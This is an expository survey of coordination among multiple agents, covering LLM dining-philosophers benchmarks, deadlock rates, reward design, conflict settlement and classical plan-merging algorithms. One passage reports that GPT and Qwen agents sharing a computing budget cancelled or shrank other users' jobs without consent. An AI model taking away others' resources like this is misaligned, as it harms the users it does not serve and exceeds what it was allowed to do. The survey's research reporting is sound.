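The researchers called the grabbing-order prompt "resource ordering", although it does not number the forks. It tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left, and to wait if the first fork is taken. This turns out to be a global order in disguise. With the numbering used earlier, in which fork 0 is on philosopher 0's left and fork 1 on the right, the philosophers pick up their forks as follows:

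- philosopher 0 takes fork 1, then fork 0
- philosopher 1 takes fork 1, then fork 2
- philosopher 2 takes fork 3, then fork 2
- philosopher 3 takes fork 3, then fork 4
- philosopher 4 takes fork 0, then fork 4

All five follow the order 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, so the proof for ordered resources applies. This prompt also gave the most meals of any five-philosopher condition, and the same number in every game. The agents were in effect running a small program that someone else had written, so this condition tests whether a model can follow a rule rather than whether a group can find one. The prompt also had the lowest fairness score of all the conditions the researchers tried on Gemini, 0.409 on a scale where 1 means that everyone ate equally.

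Groups of ten philosophers deadlocked much less often than groups of five because a deadlock at a round table has to include everyone. If each philosopher reaches left nine times out of ten, the chance that all of them do so together is about 59% for five and 35% for ten. The measured deadlock rate fell much further, from 90% to 10%. That would fit a weaker habit of reaching left, with many chances to deadlock in each game, since a coincidence that is rare among five agents is much rarer among ten. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell similarly, from 76.7% to 16.7%. Larger groups are not safer in general, however. In a kitchen with one knife and one board, two cooks can deadlock if each holds one and waits for the other, no matter how many other cooks are there.

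### Does the protocol decide, or the model?

DPBench concludes that the protocol, "not the model's capability", determines whether a model coordinates or deadlocks. The results support the claim about the protocol better than the claim about capability. Changing the rules cut one model's deadlock rate from 90% to zero or close to it, a large effect even with only 20 games per condition. (No deadlocks in 20 games is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.) However, the researchers tried most of the changes on only one model, the one that deadlocked the most. The paper's first table also shows that models differ under a single protocol. The intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 to 47% and 74 to 97%, do not overlap.

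The deadlock count may also include games that stalled because agents chose to wait. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of games when the philosophers took turns, although random play never deadlocked in that mode. The researchers think that Claude and Grok tend to wait by default when taking turns, and that this was enough to stall the table. Yet the philosophers played by Claude ate more per step than those played by Gemini, which never deadlocked. Stalls caused by too much waiting need a different remedy from deadlocks in which five agents each hold a fork.

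Even the forks-in-hand case is not quite a deadlock in the operating-systems sense, because every philosopher can always release a fork, and one release would break the loop if the game went on. DPBench measures how often agents get into this state and provides less evidence about whether they could get out of it.

In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), who also built DPBench, offer a partial check with newer models on the same game. They had the philosophers act one at a time. With five at the table, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.4 in 53% and the small open model Qwen3-14B in 87%. All played under the same protocol, so the differences must come from the models or from the way the researchers ran them.

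Agents can deadlock even when they take turns. If five philosophers each take their left fork in turn, the first four moves don't cause a deadlock, but the fifth completes the loop. The fifth philosopher sees only its own two forks, so it can tell that the right one is taken but not that all the others are holding just one fork and waiting. As far as it knows, the neighbour holding that fork may be about to eat.

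GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when taking turns in DPBench, while GPT-5.4 deadlocked in more than half of its games here. The newer model probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the game had changed too. Eating was now a separate action, and the instructions asked each philosopher to eat as many meals as possible and no longer mentioned the group's total or fairness. The comparison gives some support to the view that rules and wording matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the choice of model is irrelevant.

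### A high score with nobody eating

Hasan and BusiReddyGari mainly studied how to score dining-philosophers games. They ran 630 games on seven models or versions of models, with five, ten or fifteen philosophers per game, and gave each game a single reward. Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 in the five-philosopher games, even though no philosopher ate.

The reward includes a bonus for avoiding deadlock, which a group can collect without eating, because philosophers who never pick up a fork never deadlock. In the extreme case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.0 in every condition of a smaller experiment while doing nothing, because its replies contained no tool calls that the program could read. DPBench's fairness score can also be high when nobody eats. When Gemini received no goals, every game ended in deadlock and nobody ate, but the fairness score was 1.

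Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on the reward, using a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. With five philosophers, the trained model averaged 0.008 meals per step, compared with 0.020 for the original, and deadlocked slightly more often. The average rewards were too close to tell apart. They trained the model only once, for sixteen steps, so the result is weak evidence about what longer training could do. They suggest rewarding groups for avoiding deadlock only if they also make progress, and reporting meals and deadlocks separately.

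### Who wins when two agents want the same thing

The designer of a shared environment has to decide what happens when several agents request the same thing in the same step. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of settling such requests. The program can reject every agent competing for a square, or carry out the requests one by one in the order they arrive. It can also pick a winner, either the agent with the highest fixed priority, the one with the best random ticket, or the one favoured by a ranking that rotates with each step.

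Their agents were simple scripts that followed the shortest path to a goal and did not try to coordinate. In one task, six of them had to get through a doorway within 24 steps. In another, four agents each had to visit a shared central square and return home.

| Rule | Reached goal, doorway | Eight or more failed moves in a row, doorway | Reached goal, shared square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all contenders | 31.25% | 68.75% | 0% |
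| One by one, in order of arrival | 89.58% | 4.17% | 100% |
| Fixed priority | 91.67% | 7.64% | 100% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% | 100% |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 8.33% | 100% |

Rejecting all competing requests seems fair, and the result doesn't depend on which request arrived first. But it recreates the problem of identical agents. If two of them try to enter the same square and both fail, they stay where they were, and a script that always picks the shortest path will try again. Any rule that picks a winner breaks this symmetry. The four other rules did about equally well, so how they picked the winner mattered little here.

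The rules differed in other ways. Handling requests one by one made the outcome depend on arrival order. It was also slower when six agents moved in a line, taking 5.2 steps on average instead of 3.2, because an agent whose request came too early found the square ahead still occupied. Even the best rules blocked some moves that could have succeeded. Chen and colleagues generated 120 random situations and calculated the largest number of moves that could succeed together in each. These maximums totalled 495, of which random tickets allowed 488 and rejecting all contenders 465.

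So far, there is little evidence that these rules matter for language models. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 older runs in which language models controlled between 6 and 23 agents. In the steps they could reconstruct, no two agents made valid moves to the same square, so all five rules would have given the same result. Language-model agents can evidently share a roomy environment for a long time without a conflict for the rules to resolve.

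### Crowding among the models of late 2026

The newest models have not been tested on the philosophers' game, but they have been tested in a related experiment. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to submit to either of two simulated servers, A or B. The agents could not talk or see one another's current choices. Each server turned away jobs beyond its capacity. Neither server stayed occupied from one step to the next, so agents could not hold a server and deadlock could not occur.

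In one test, server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. All sixteen agents, running on GPT-6 Luna, chose A first, and A rejected ten of them. After seeing how many requests each server had received, all ten switched to B, which could take only two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. This happened in each of 12 groups. The agents finished their jobs sooner when the researchers hid the request counts, which had mostly led them to make the same move at the same time.

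A second test had nine agents left, one round to go and the same two servers. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs, the maximum. If all nine choose A, they complete six and leave B idle. If the agents cannot coordinate, and each chooses A independently with the same probability p, they complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, when p is about 0.74.

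All the agents had just seen proof that A, which had been down, was working again. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, crowding the smaller server, and completed 4.88. The Haiku agents all still chose A when told that nine agents were competing.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. When the nine agents in a group received different numbers, Sol's completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, Sol completed 5.12, fewer than with no number. Both arrangements used the same set of numbers overall, and each model chose A about equally often in both, but only the first gave agents in the same group different inputs. Sol apparently used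 the number as a threshold, sometimes choosing B when it was high and never when it was low. Haiku ignored its number, and Luna almost did.

Under one rule in the same experiments, agents with a number below 0.22 were to choose B and the rest A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. The average fell short of eight because the numbers were random, so some groups had too few agents below the threshold and others too many. Assigning two particular agents to B would have avoided this. Instructions to choose at random don't reliably achieve the same result. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that groups of four with a shared identifier did worse than groups with private ones, even when they were told to choose randomly.

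The server experiments are not a pure test of cooperation, because each agent's only goal was to finish its own job. The same is true of *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which tested agents that each work for a different user while drawing on something shared. One of its four settings involves occupying a resource. Four agents each have to repair a software change and merge it before a deadline, and every change must first pass automatic tests on a shared machine that handles one change at a time. The tests take between 12 and 45 minutes, the deadline falls after 105 minutes, and the agents know that not everything will fit.

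With only one test machine, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents merged 65% of the value that the best possible schedule would have, and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents merged 55%. A single agent acting for all four users reached 79% with either model. The losses Paliskara and colleagues describe come mainly from using the machine in the wrong order, and they did not measure deadlock. Across their three versions of the task, teams merged pairs of changes in order of importance in only 19 to 49% of cases, compared with 97 to 100% for the single agent.

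Appointing a team leader without further guidance made things worse, at 38% and 44%. Telling the agents which changes mattered most raised Opus 5 to 97% but Sonnet 5 only to 67%. Sonnet 5 reached 95% when the agents were also told that the owner of the least important change should not use the machine at all, but the same addition lowered Opus 5 to 83%. Each variant ran only four or five times, so the differences between them are uncertain, though the general gain from a stated order is clearer.

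In another of their settings, agents share a limited budget for computing jobs and can stop one another's work. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank a colleague's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. This is preemption, as in operating systems, except that the agents themselves decide when to take resources away. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, though the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk might not have considered the result better.

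Message timing also mattered in the group-booking setting. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and other agents could confirm the order before taking it into account. In 94 to 99% of runs, the request had been sent to the agent that confirmed the order, but it had reached that agent's working context in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of these runs and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns of the same cases without the block.

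## Finding conflicts between plans and ordering them away

An agent that chooses one action at a time, like the philosophers in DPBench, learns of a conflict only when it happens. If agents write out their plans first, a program can compare the plans, find the steps where one agent would spoil another's work, and add orderings that keep those steps apart. A bad choice made before the agents act wastes only computing time.

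### Causal links and threats

A partial-order plan orders two steps only where their order matters. It consists of steps, orderings between them, and causal links, which record what each step is for. A causal link ⟨s₁, s₂, c⟩ means that step s₁ makes true a condition c that step s₂ needs. The plan's steps include a dummy start step, whose effects are the initial facts, and a dummy goal step, whose preconditions are the goal facts. In a finished plan, every precondition of every step has a causal link that supports it.

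Suppose Ana is making meringues and Ben is making bread in a kitchen with one mixer. Ana fits the whisk and then whips her egg whites, so her plan contains the link ⟨fit whisk, whip whites, the whisk is on the mixer⟩. Ben will fit the dough hook, which makes that condition false. If he does so between Ana's two steps, she can't whip the whites.

In general, a third step s₃ threatens the link ⟨s₁, s₂, c⟩ if it makes c false and the orderings allow it to fall between s₁ and s₂. There are two repairs:

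- Place s₃ before s₁, which then makes c true again.
- Place s₃ after s₂, which by then no longer needs c.

Each repair adds one ordering, and either may be impossible. For example, nothing can go before the start step. A new ordering can also contradict earlier ones, creating a cycle that makes the plan impossible to carry out because a step would have to come before itself.

### The multiagent plan coordination problem

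Cox, Durfee and Bartold (2005), in *A Distributed Framework for Solving the Multiagent Plan Coordination Problem*, apply this idea to several agents that have each already made a complete plan for their own goal. The problem is to decide whether some subset of all their steps can be ordered so that it achieves every agent's goal.

Because the agents work at the same time, a planner must consider what is true during a step as well as before and after it. Cox and colleagues therefore give each step "inconditions", facts that hold while the step is under way. A parallel-step threat exists when two agents' steps have contradictory effects or inconditions and nothing in the plan stops them from overlapping. For example, Ben's and Ana's steps threaten each other if the floor is wet while he mops it and must be dry while she carries a tray across. The planner can remove the threat by marking the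 two steps as non-simultaneous, without deciding which goes first. It can always do this, whatever else it decides, so it can ignore these threats during the search and leave them to a final pass or to the agents themselves.

Agents that plan separately also duplicate work. If Ana and Ben each plan a trip to the cellar for flour, one trip may be enough. One step can replace another if it produces everything that later steps needed from the other and is not already required to come after any of those steps. To merge the trips, the program changes the causal links that start at Ben's trip to start at Ana's, then deletes the links that lead into Ben's trip and the trip itself.

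One merge can make another possible. If Ben was going to fetch the cellar key first, he can now drop that step too. Merging can also create threats. Suppose Cleo planned to take the leftover flour back down after Ana's baking and before Ben's trip. That was harmless while Ben was fetching his own flour, but now that he relies on Ana's, Cleo's step threatens the link.

The search algorithm deals with threats and merges together:

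1. Begin with no solution, and put all the agents' plans, side by side, into a queue as one joint plan.
2. Take a joint plan out of the queue. If the queue is empty, stop and return the best solution found.
3. If this plan cannot lead to anything better than the best solution so far, discard it and return to line 2.
4. If the plan has no threats and no cycles, and has fewer steps than the best solution so far, record it as the new best.
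5. Choose one threat or possible merge, and make a new plan for each way of handling it. A threat gives one plan with the threatening step before the link and one with it after. A possible merge gives one plan with the merge and one without.
6. Put the new plans into the queue and return to line 2.

The search continues after it finds a workable plan because that plan may contain redundant steps. It ends with a joint plan that has as few steps as possible.

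### Two tools and one bad combination

Ana and Ben share an oven as well as the mixer, and each has a plan with four steps in a fixed order.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fit the whisk | heat the oven to 220° |
| 2 | whip the egg whites | bake flatbreads |
| 3 | set the oven to 100° | fit the dough hook |
| 4 | bake the meringues | knead tomorrow's dough |

The steps are A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. Each cook has one causal link for the mixer and one for the oven, and the step in which the other cook resets the same tool threatens each link. To remove these threats, one cook has to finish with the mixer before the other changes the attachment, and one has to finish with the oven before the other changes the temperature. Either cook can go first with each tool, so there are four combinations.

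| First at the mixer | First at the oven | Added orderings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | A2 before B3, B2 before A3 | works, execution length 4 |
| Ana | Ana | A2 before B3, A4 before B1 | works, execution length 8 |
| Ben | Ben | B4 before A1, B2 before A3 | works, execution length 8 |
| Ben | Ana | B4 before A1, A4 before B1 | cycle |

In the first combination, the cooks work side by side and swap tools halfway through. In the second and third, one cook finishes before the other starts. In the last, Ana can't start until Ben has kneaded his dough, and Ben can't start until Ana has baked her meringues. This is a deadlock, and it is found before either cook picks up a tool.

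Two considerate cooks could easily choose it. If Ana decides who uses the mixer first, Ben decides who uses the oven first, and each lets the other go first, neither choice looks wrong when each tool is considered alone. The algorithm above avoids this problem because it resolves threats one after another in the same joint plan. Once it has put B4 before A1, all of Ben's steps come before all of Ana's, so no threats over the oven remain.

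The trap matters when agents divide up the search, as Cox and colleagues also had them do. Each threat or possible merge became a decision for one agent, and the agents exchanged messages until their decisions were compatible. Most constraints involve only a few decisions, but the ban on cycles can involve all of them. To limit this, Cox and colleagues grouped decisions that concern the same plan, merged groups that shared a plan, and checked each group separately for cycles.

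They tested this with two to ten simulated agents arranged in a ring, so that each had conflicts only with its two neighbours. The agents needed far fewer messages when each took the decisions that concerned its own plan than when decisions were assigned at random. When every agent could conflict with every other, the agents saved many messages by accepting a plan up to five merges short of the best, and the plans they found were never more than one merge short. However, the plans in these tests interacted little, with only about five threats and five merges to settle among ten agents with ten steps each.

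The algorithm is also limited because it judges quality by the number of steps. All three workable combinations in the kitchen have eight, so this measure doesn't favour the one that finishes in half the time. *Optimal Temporal Plan Merging* (Marcon dos Santos and Adams, 2020) gives an algorithm that also merges separately made plans but minimises the total time, and proves that the algorithm's results are optimal.

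### Actions that must coincide

A plan can't require two agents to lift a table at the same time just by ordering one action before another. In *Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, Boutilier and Brafman (1997) consider two agents that have to move a large set of blocks to another room. They can put the blocks on a table and carry it, but if only one of them lifts, the blocks slide off.

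Boutilier and Brafman give each action a list of the other actions that must, or must not, happen at the same time for it to have its stated effects, so the planner doesn't have to consider every combination of the agents' actions. For example, an agent can pick up a block only if nobody else is picking up the same block at that moment. Lowering one side of a table also makes whatever is on it fall to the floor if nobody lowers the other side at the same time. Orderings in the plan can then be "before" (<), "after" (>), "at the same time" (=) or "not at the same time" (≠).

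For a single block, their planner produces this joint plan:

1. An agent puts the block on the table.
2. One agent lifts the left side while another lifts the right.
3. Both move the table to the second room.
4. One lowers its side, so the block slides off.
5. The other lowers its side.

The second step comes from a new kind of repair. Lifting one side would tip the block off, which threatens the causal link between putting the block on the table and moving it. Instead of placing the lift earlier or later, the planner adds a simultaneous lift of the other side, so that the harmful effect never occurs. The planner also looks for actions that might coincide with one they must not coincide with, such as a lift while someone is still putting the block down. For these it uses the two familiar repairs. (The names of the repairs vary. Placing the threatening step first is "demotion" for Boutilier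 and Brafman and "promotion" for Cox and colleagues.)

Boutilier and Brafman prove that every plan their planner returns will work, and that it can find a plan whenever one exists. But they assume that one program plans for the whole team, and that the agents have a shared clock or some other way to synchronize their actions. A plan for two robots to lift at the same time is useless if neither can tell when the other is ready.

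### Comparing tasks before planning the details

All these methods compare individual steps, and long plans have many. Clement (2002), in *Abstract Reasoning for Multiagent Coordination and Planning*, developed an idea of his adviser Edmund Durfee for finding conflicts earlier. Each agent has a hierarchy of tasks. A broad task such as "make dessert" breaks down into smaller tasks and finally into actions, sometimes with several alternatives. For each broad task, a program summarizes the conditions and resource quantities that the actions below it may involve. The summary separates what the task must do, however the agent carries it out, from what it only may do. The program can compute these summaries once for a whole domain, before anyone knows which tasks will come up.

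Clement's example is a factory with a production manager, a facilities manager who services the machines, and an inventory manager who moves parts. Servicing a machine while it is making something can damage the machine or the parts. If the summaries of two tasks have nothing in common, the managers need not discuss them. If two tasks would conflict only when they overlap, the managers can put them in order. If the summaries aren't detailed enough to tell, the program breaks one task down a level and compares again. One of Clement's search rules starts with the task involved in the most threats, which in the factory is maintenance.

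The level of detail at which the agents stop expanding their plans affects the quality of the joint plan. In the kitchen, the summaries of "make meringues" and "make bread" both include the mixer and the oven, so the only safe arrangement at that level is to do one whole task after the other, which takes eight time steps. One level down, where each task divides into mixing and baking, a program can find the swap that takes four. Clement shows that working with summaries can exponentially reduce the computation and communication that coordination requires, and suggests that agents weigh the time spent searching against the time a better plan would save.

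### What the search costs

Clement also proves that resolving threats is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a given set of orderings works, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. With t separate threats and two repairs for each, there may be 2ᵗ combinations to try.

The difficulty of coordinating plans does not necessarily come from the number of agents. Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *From One to Many*, call an action private if it involves only facts that no other agent's actions touch, and public otherwise. For a delivery truck, driving is private, while loading a package is public if another truck could also pick it up from the same place. They call the public actions in an agent's plan its coordination points. An agent may take many private steps between two coordination points without other agents needing to know about them.

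Their algorithm first assumes that each of the k agents needs at most one coordination point, so δ = 1. It then works as follows:

1. Each agent chooses up to δ public actions and assigns each to one of kδ places in a common order.
2. The algorithm checks that some agent supplies every shared precondition in time, and that nobody destroys it before it is needed. This is the causal-link test again.
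3. Each agent checks, on its own, that it can fill the gaps with private actions.
4. If no combination of choices passes, the algorithm raises δ by one and starts again.

An agent with a public actions has

Σ C(kδ, d) · aᵈ, summed over d from 1 to δ,

possible choices in the first step, where C(kδ, d) is the number of ways to choose d places out of kδ. Ten agents with ten public actions and two coordination points each have 19,200 choices apiece. With twenty agents the figure is 78,400. With ten agents and three coordination points, it is about 4.1 million. Doubling the team multiplies the choices by about four, while one more coordination point multiplies them by more than 200.

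In all, the time needed is at most of the order of

f(I) · exp(δ) + exp(δω),

where I is the cost of planning for a single agent, f allows for having to plan around fixed public actions, and exp(x) stands for something that grows exponentially with x. The last quantity, ω, measures how tightly the agents are connected. To find it, Brafman and Domshlak draw a graph that joins two agents if one can supply or destroy a condition the other needs, or if both can do so for a third agent. Then ω is the graph's tree-width, which is 1 for any branching network without loops, however large, and close to the number of agents if everyone is joined to everyone else. The number of agents appears in the full formula too, but not as an exponent. If δ and ω stay fixed while the team grows, planning time grows only polynomially, so long as planning for each agent alone is manageable.

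In a crowded environment, ω may grow with the number of agents. If every cook needs the same knife, any cook who takes it destroys a condition that all the others need, so every cook is linked to every other. One shared tool is therefore enough to bring the number of agents back into the exponent. The formula is only an upper limit, so particular problems may still be easy.

Brafman and Domshlak also found that agents' plans are less tightly connected when an agent names who will supply a condition and when, instead of requiring only that somebody supplies it. Suppose any of twenty growers could bring a cook tomatoes. The plans of all twenty have to fit together unless the cook names one grower, in which case the others only have to avoid interfering with the delivery. In the best case, naming the supplier and the time reduces ω from about the number of agents to 1.

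### Restrictions chosen before the plans exist

Sometimes agents can't coordinate their plans themselves, because they can't communicate or won't change their plans for others. A coordinator can then restrict the agents before they plan, so that any plans they make will fit together. Social laws do something similar with rules that hold for every task. *Solving the Plan Coordination Problem* (Scharpff, 2010) studies the case where each agent already knows its tasks and only has to decide their order.

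Suppose Ana has to slice onions and make soup, while Ben has to make stock and fry the onions. Ben can't fry the onions until Ana has sliced them, and Ana can't make the soup until Ben has made the stock. Each chooses the order of their own two tasks. If Ana starts with the soup and Ben with the frying, each waits for the other. Requiring Ana to slice the onions before making the soup prevents this, whichever order Ben chooses.

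Scharpff looks for the smallest number of such restrictions, so that agents keep as much freedom as possible. This is harder than finding orderings for plans that already exist. A single combination of local plans that contains a cycle is enough to show that a set of restrictions fails, but showing that the set works requires ruling out a cycle in every combination. Checking a proposed set is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" answer always has a short proof but a "yes" answer may not.

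Finding the smallest set of restrictions is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it is as hard as any problem at that level and a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". A first-level problem asks one kind of question, such as whether there is a set of orderings that removes all threats. This problem asks whether there is a set of at most K restrictions such that, for every combination of local plans, no cycle appears. Even if a machine could check each proposed set instantly, nobody knows a fast way to find the right one. *Coordination for Agents with Freedom of Choice* reports the same two results for tasks with preconditions and effects.

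Scharpff's program solved almost all problems with up to 50 undecided pairs of tasks within an hour. A quick method for larger problems doesn't look for the smallest set. It gives depth 0 to tasks with no prerequisites, and gives every other task a depth one greater than that of its deepest prerequisite. Each agent must then do its tasks in order of depth. Along any chain of orderings the depth never falls, and it rises whenever the chain passes from one agent to another, so a chain that leaves an agent can't return to the task where it began. The same argument applies to taking resources in increasing order.

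Depth ordering can restrict agents far more than necessary. In the soup example, it makes Ana slice first and Ben prepare the stock before frying, though one restriction would be enough. Scharpff describes a family of problems in which a single restriction is enough, but this method fixes the order of every undecided pair.

### A language model as the repairer

The methods described so far need a formal description of every action and its effects, which agents entering an unfamiliar house don't have. *ELHPlan*, by Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025), also compares plans before acting, but uses a language model to write and repair them.

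A central planner collects the agents' observations and prompts the model to write an "action chain" for each agent, a short sequence of actions with a stated intention, such as placing two plates on the kitchen table. Where there isn't yet enough information to plan, for instance because the agent is about to enter an unexplored room, the model writes "replan" as a placeholder. Before an agent acts, the program checks that its next action is possible, given all the agents' observations. It also checks whether two agents have chosen actions on the same object. If both are about to pick up the same apple, the program sends the model both chains and both agents' observations, with a note that the chains overlap and a request for new chains and intentions.

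Ling and colleagues compared ELHPlan with two earlier systems, CoELA and REVECA, in simulated homes that the agents had to explore, and found that it mainly saved computation. In one benchmark, two ELHPlan agents using GPT-4o took 54.1 steps on average to finish their household tasks, compared with 49.7 for REVECA. But ELHPlan used 22,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task instead of 73,000, and 79 seconds of computing time instead of 411. In a longer transport task, ELHPlan delivered at most 79% of the objects, compared with 78% for CoELA and 87% for REVECA. Its agents also walked further than those of the best competing system in both benchmarks.

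Planning ahead mattered more than repairing conflicts. Household tasks took 63% more steps when Ling and colleagues made the agents plan one action at a time, and 19% more when they removed the stated intentions. In tests with two to five agents, the program called the model to resolve a conflict only about twice per task, which used 7% of the tokens. Ling and colleagues interpret this as evidence that action chains prevent conflicts. The low number of calls may also reflect the setting, since a few agents spread over a whole house seldom need the same thing at the same time.

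None of this is guaranteed to work. Ling and colleagues report that the model sometimes produced actions that broke the constraints it had been given. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, and the models of late 2026 may make such mistakes less often. The check for conflicts would also miss the deadlock over the knife and the board, because the two cooks reach for different objects. The program would let both go ahead, then find that the next action is impossible and ask the model to revise the chain. No part of the procedure looks for cycles, so the revised chain may or may not tell one of the cooks to put something down.

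## Releasing objects after use

Cooks can save one another a lot of waiting by putting the knife down when they finish chopping. A planning program won't include that step unless the goal requires it, because its plan ends as soon as the goal is met. If the goal is only that the onions are sliced, the plan ends with the knife still in the cook's hand. Adding a release condition to the goal prevents this by requiring the agent to have let go of anything others may need.

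Singh and colleagues use such a condition in *TWOSTEP*, where a language model gives a helper agent a subgoal (a partial goal state) and a main agent completes the rest of the task. In their example, the helper is a cook who boils water and then stands holding the pot. The cook has reached the subgoal "the water has boiled" but blocks the main agent. If the subgoal also requires the helper's hands to be empty, the cook has to put the pot down to reach it.

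### A block that nobody can use

In the blocks world, a missing release can make the goal impossible. In the three-block problem, b2 starts on b3 and b3 on b1, and the goal is to have b3 on b2 and b1 on b3. A natural job for the helper is to clear b3. The shortest plan for this has one step, unstacking b2 from b3, which leaves b2 in the helper's hand.

The main agent then plans from the state that the helper leaves behind. In *TWOSTEP*, it starts with the environment facts as the helper changed them but keeps its own agent facts, so its hand is empty.

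| | If the helper still holds b2 | If the helper has put b2 down |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | on the table, under b3 | on the table, under b3 |
| b3 | on b1, clear | on b1, clear |
| b2 | not clear, not on the table, not on a block | on the table, clear |
| Main agent's plan | none exists | unstack b3 from b1, stack b3 on b2, pickup b1, stack b1 on b3 |

No plan exists in the first case because the main agent can't stack b3 on b2 until b2 is clear, and no available action can make it clear. Putting b2 down or stacking it on something would work, but the main agent would have to be holding b2, and it can only lift a block that is already clear. Unstacking another block from b2 would also work, but there is nothing on b2, and no agent can stack anything there until b2 is clear.

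Dividing the facts between two agents causes the problem. A single agent holding b2 could put it down. But when the helper holds b2, that is a fact about the helper, so it doesn't carry over to the main agent, which starts in a state that one hand working alone could never produce. In a real room the main agent could ask for the block, but in this model the helper's plan is over, and the main agent's planner has no action that would make the helper let go.

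If the subgoal also requires an empty hand, the helper's shortest plan gains a second step, putdown b2, and the main agent has a four-step plan. The extra step doesn't delay the main agent, which can lift b3 while the helper puts b2 down.

A subgoal that only requires an empty hand is already met at the start, so the shortest plan would be for the helper to do nothing. In *TWOSTEP* the model's subgoal for this problem was that b2 is on the table and the arm is empty. Requiring an empty arm is redundant here, because the helper has to let go of b2 to get it onto the table. It would matter if the helper were holding something the rest of the subgoal doesn't mention, such as the knife when the subgoal is "the onions are in slices".

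When a subgoal is faulty, *TWOSTEP* falls back on a single agent instead of failing. If a subgoal left out a release, the team would therefore lose its helper but could still complete the task.

### Wording the condition

Singh and colleagues put the release instruction in a worked example about bartending, not in their general instructions to the model. In the example, the helper pours an ingredient into a shaker. According to the accompanying reasoning, the helper should also "release all objects that the main agent might need for its own ...", and the subgoal ends with "all hands are empty". GPT-4 applied the idea in other domains, often repeating the sentence word for word.

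| Domain | Release condition in GPT-4's English subgoal | Release condition in the PDDL goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | the arm is empty | the arm is empty |
| Robots carrying balls between rooms | all grippers are free | the left and right grippers are free |
| Robots building towers | no unplaced blocks are left | the robot has no block |
| Changing tyres | all hands are empty | none |

The tyre-changing domain has no facts about holding, so "all hands are empty" has no counterpart in it. In the sample plan, the agent inflates both tyres while they and the pump are inside the closed boot. In the paper's example of translating a tyre subgoal into PDDL, the subgoal is that the tyre is inflated and the pump is in the boot, but the model's translation keeps only the first half. This did no harm because the pump never has to leave the boot. If it did, as it might in another domain, the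 omission would remove the release condition, and the planner could not detect the loss. A program could catch such losses by checking every translated subgoal for the facts that count as release in its domain.

The planner for household agents in *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) words the condition differently. Its instructions to the language model forbid subgoals about temporary states such as an empty hand, and call "hand empty" too vague. They ask for a destination instead, such as the remote control being on the coffee table. A destination specifies where an object ends up, which "hands are empty" does not, but it covers only the objects the model mentions. The blocks-world subgoal includes both a destination and an empty hand.

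Release can also be automatic. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a test of planning in a grid world, includes a planner that adds a "drop" after every pickup a mission requires. In one mission, a single agent must fetch a grey ball and then walk to the ball lying ahead of it. If the agent is still carrying the grey ball, no ball lies ahead of it, so it has blocked itself from completing the second instruction.

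### Holding on until the end

A release condition applies only to the state in which a plan ends. An agent that picks up the knife in its first step and puts it down in its last step satisfies the condition, even if it cuts only twice in between.

An agent's shortest plan often keeps an object in hand between uses. Suppose Ana picks up the knife in step 1, cuts in step 2, does six steps of other work, cuts again in step 9 and puts the knife down in step 10. If she also put it down in step 3, she would have to pick it up again later, and her plan would take 12 steps. A program that minimises her steps therefore leaves the knife in her hand. But if Ben is waiting for it, the early release lets him pick it up in step 4 instead of step 11. Whether that is worth two more of Ana's steps depends on who would otherwise finish last, which a program that plans only for Ana can't determine.

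The wait wastes less time if Ben has something else to do. *OSDAG* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list a team's tasks and which must come before others. A scheduler then gives each robot any of its tasks that is ready to start, after checking that the robot can reach the object and is holding whatever the task requires. In a simulated task where robots passed cubes to one another, the team took 26.0 seconds, compared with 41.6 when each robot had to follow a fixed order and wait whenever its next task wasn't ready. Without the ordering information, every run failed in all five tasks tested, because robots tried to handle the same object at once or acted in the wrong order.

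A planner can also track what an agent occupies during an action. In *A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (2025), when an arm starts to move a block, the arm becomes unavailable and the block no longer counts as clear or on the table. Other agents' plans must work around both during the move.

### Free, but not usable

An object can be free but not ready for the next agent. In Singh and colleagues' bartending example, the bartender has to clean a shot glass before filling it with a different ingredient. A helper that pours its ingredient and puts the dirty glass on the table has met the release condition. This is a much milder problem than the missing b2, because the environment facts record that the glass is dirty, so the main agent's planner can add a cleaning step or use another glass.

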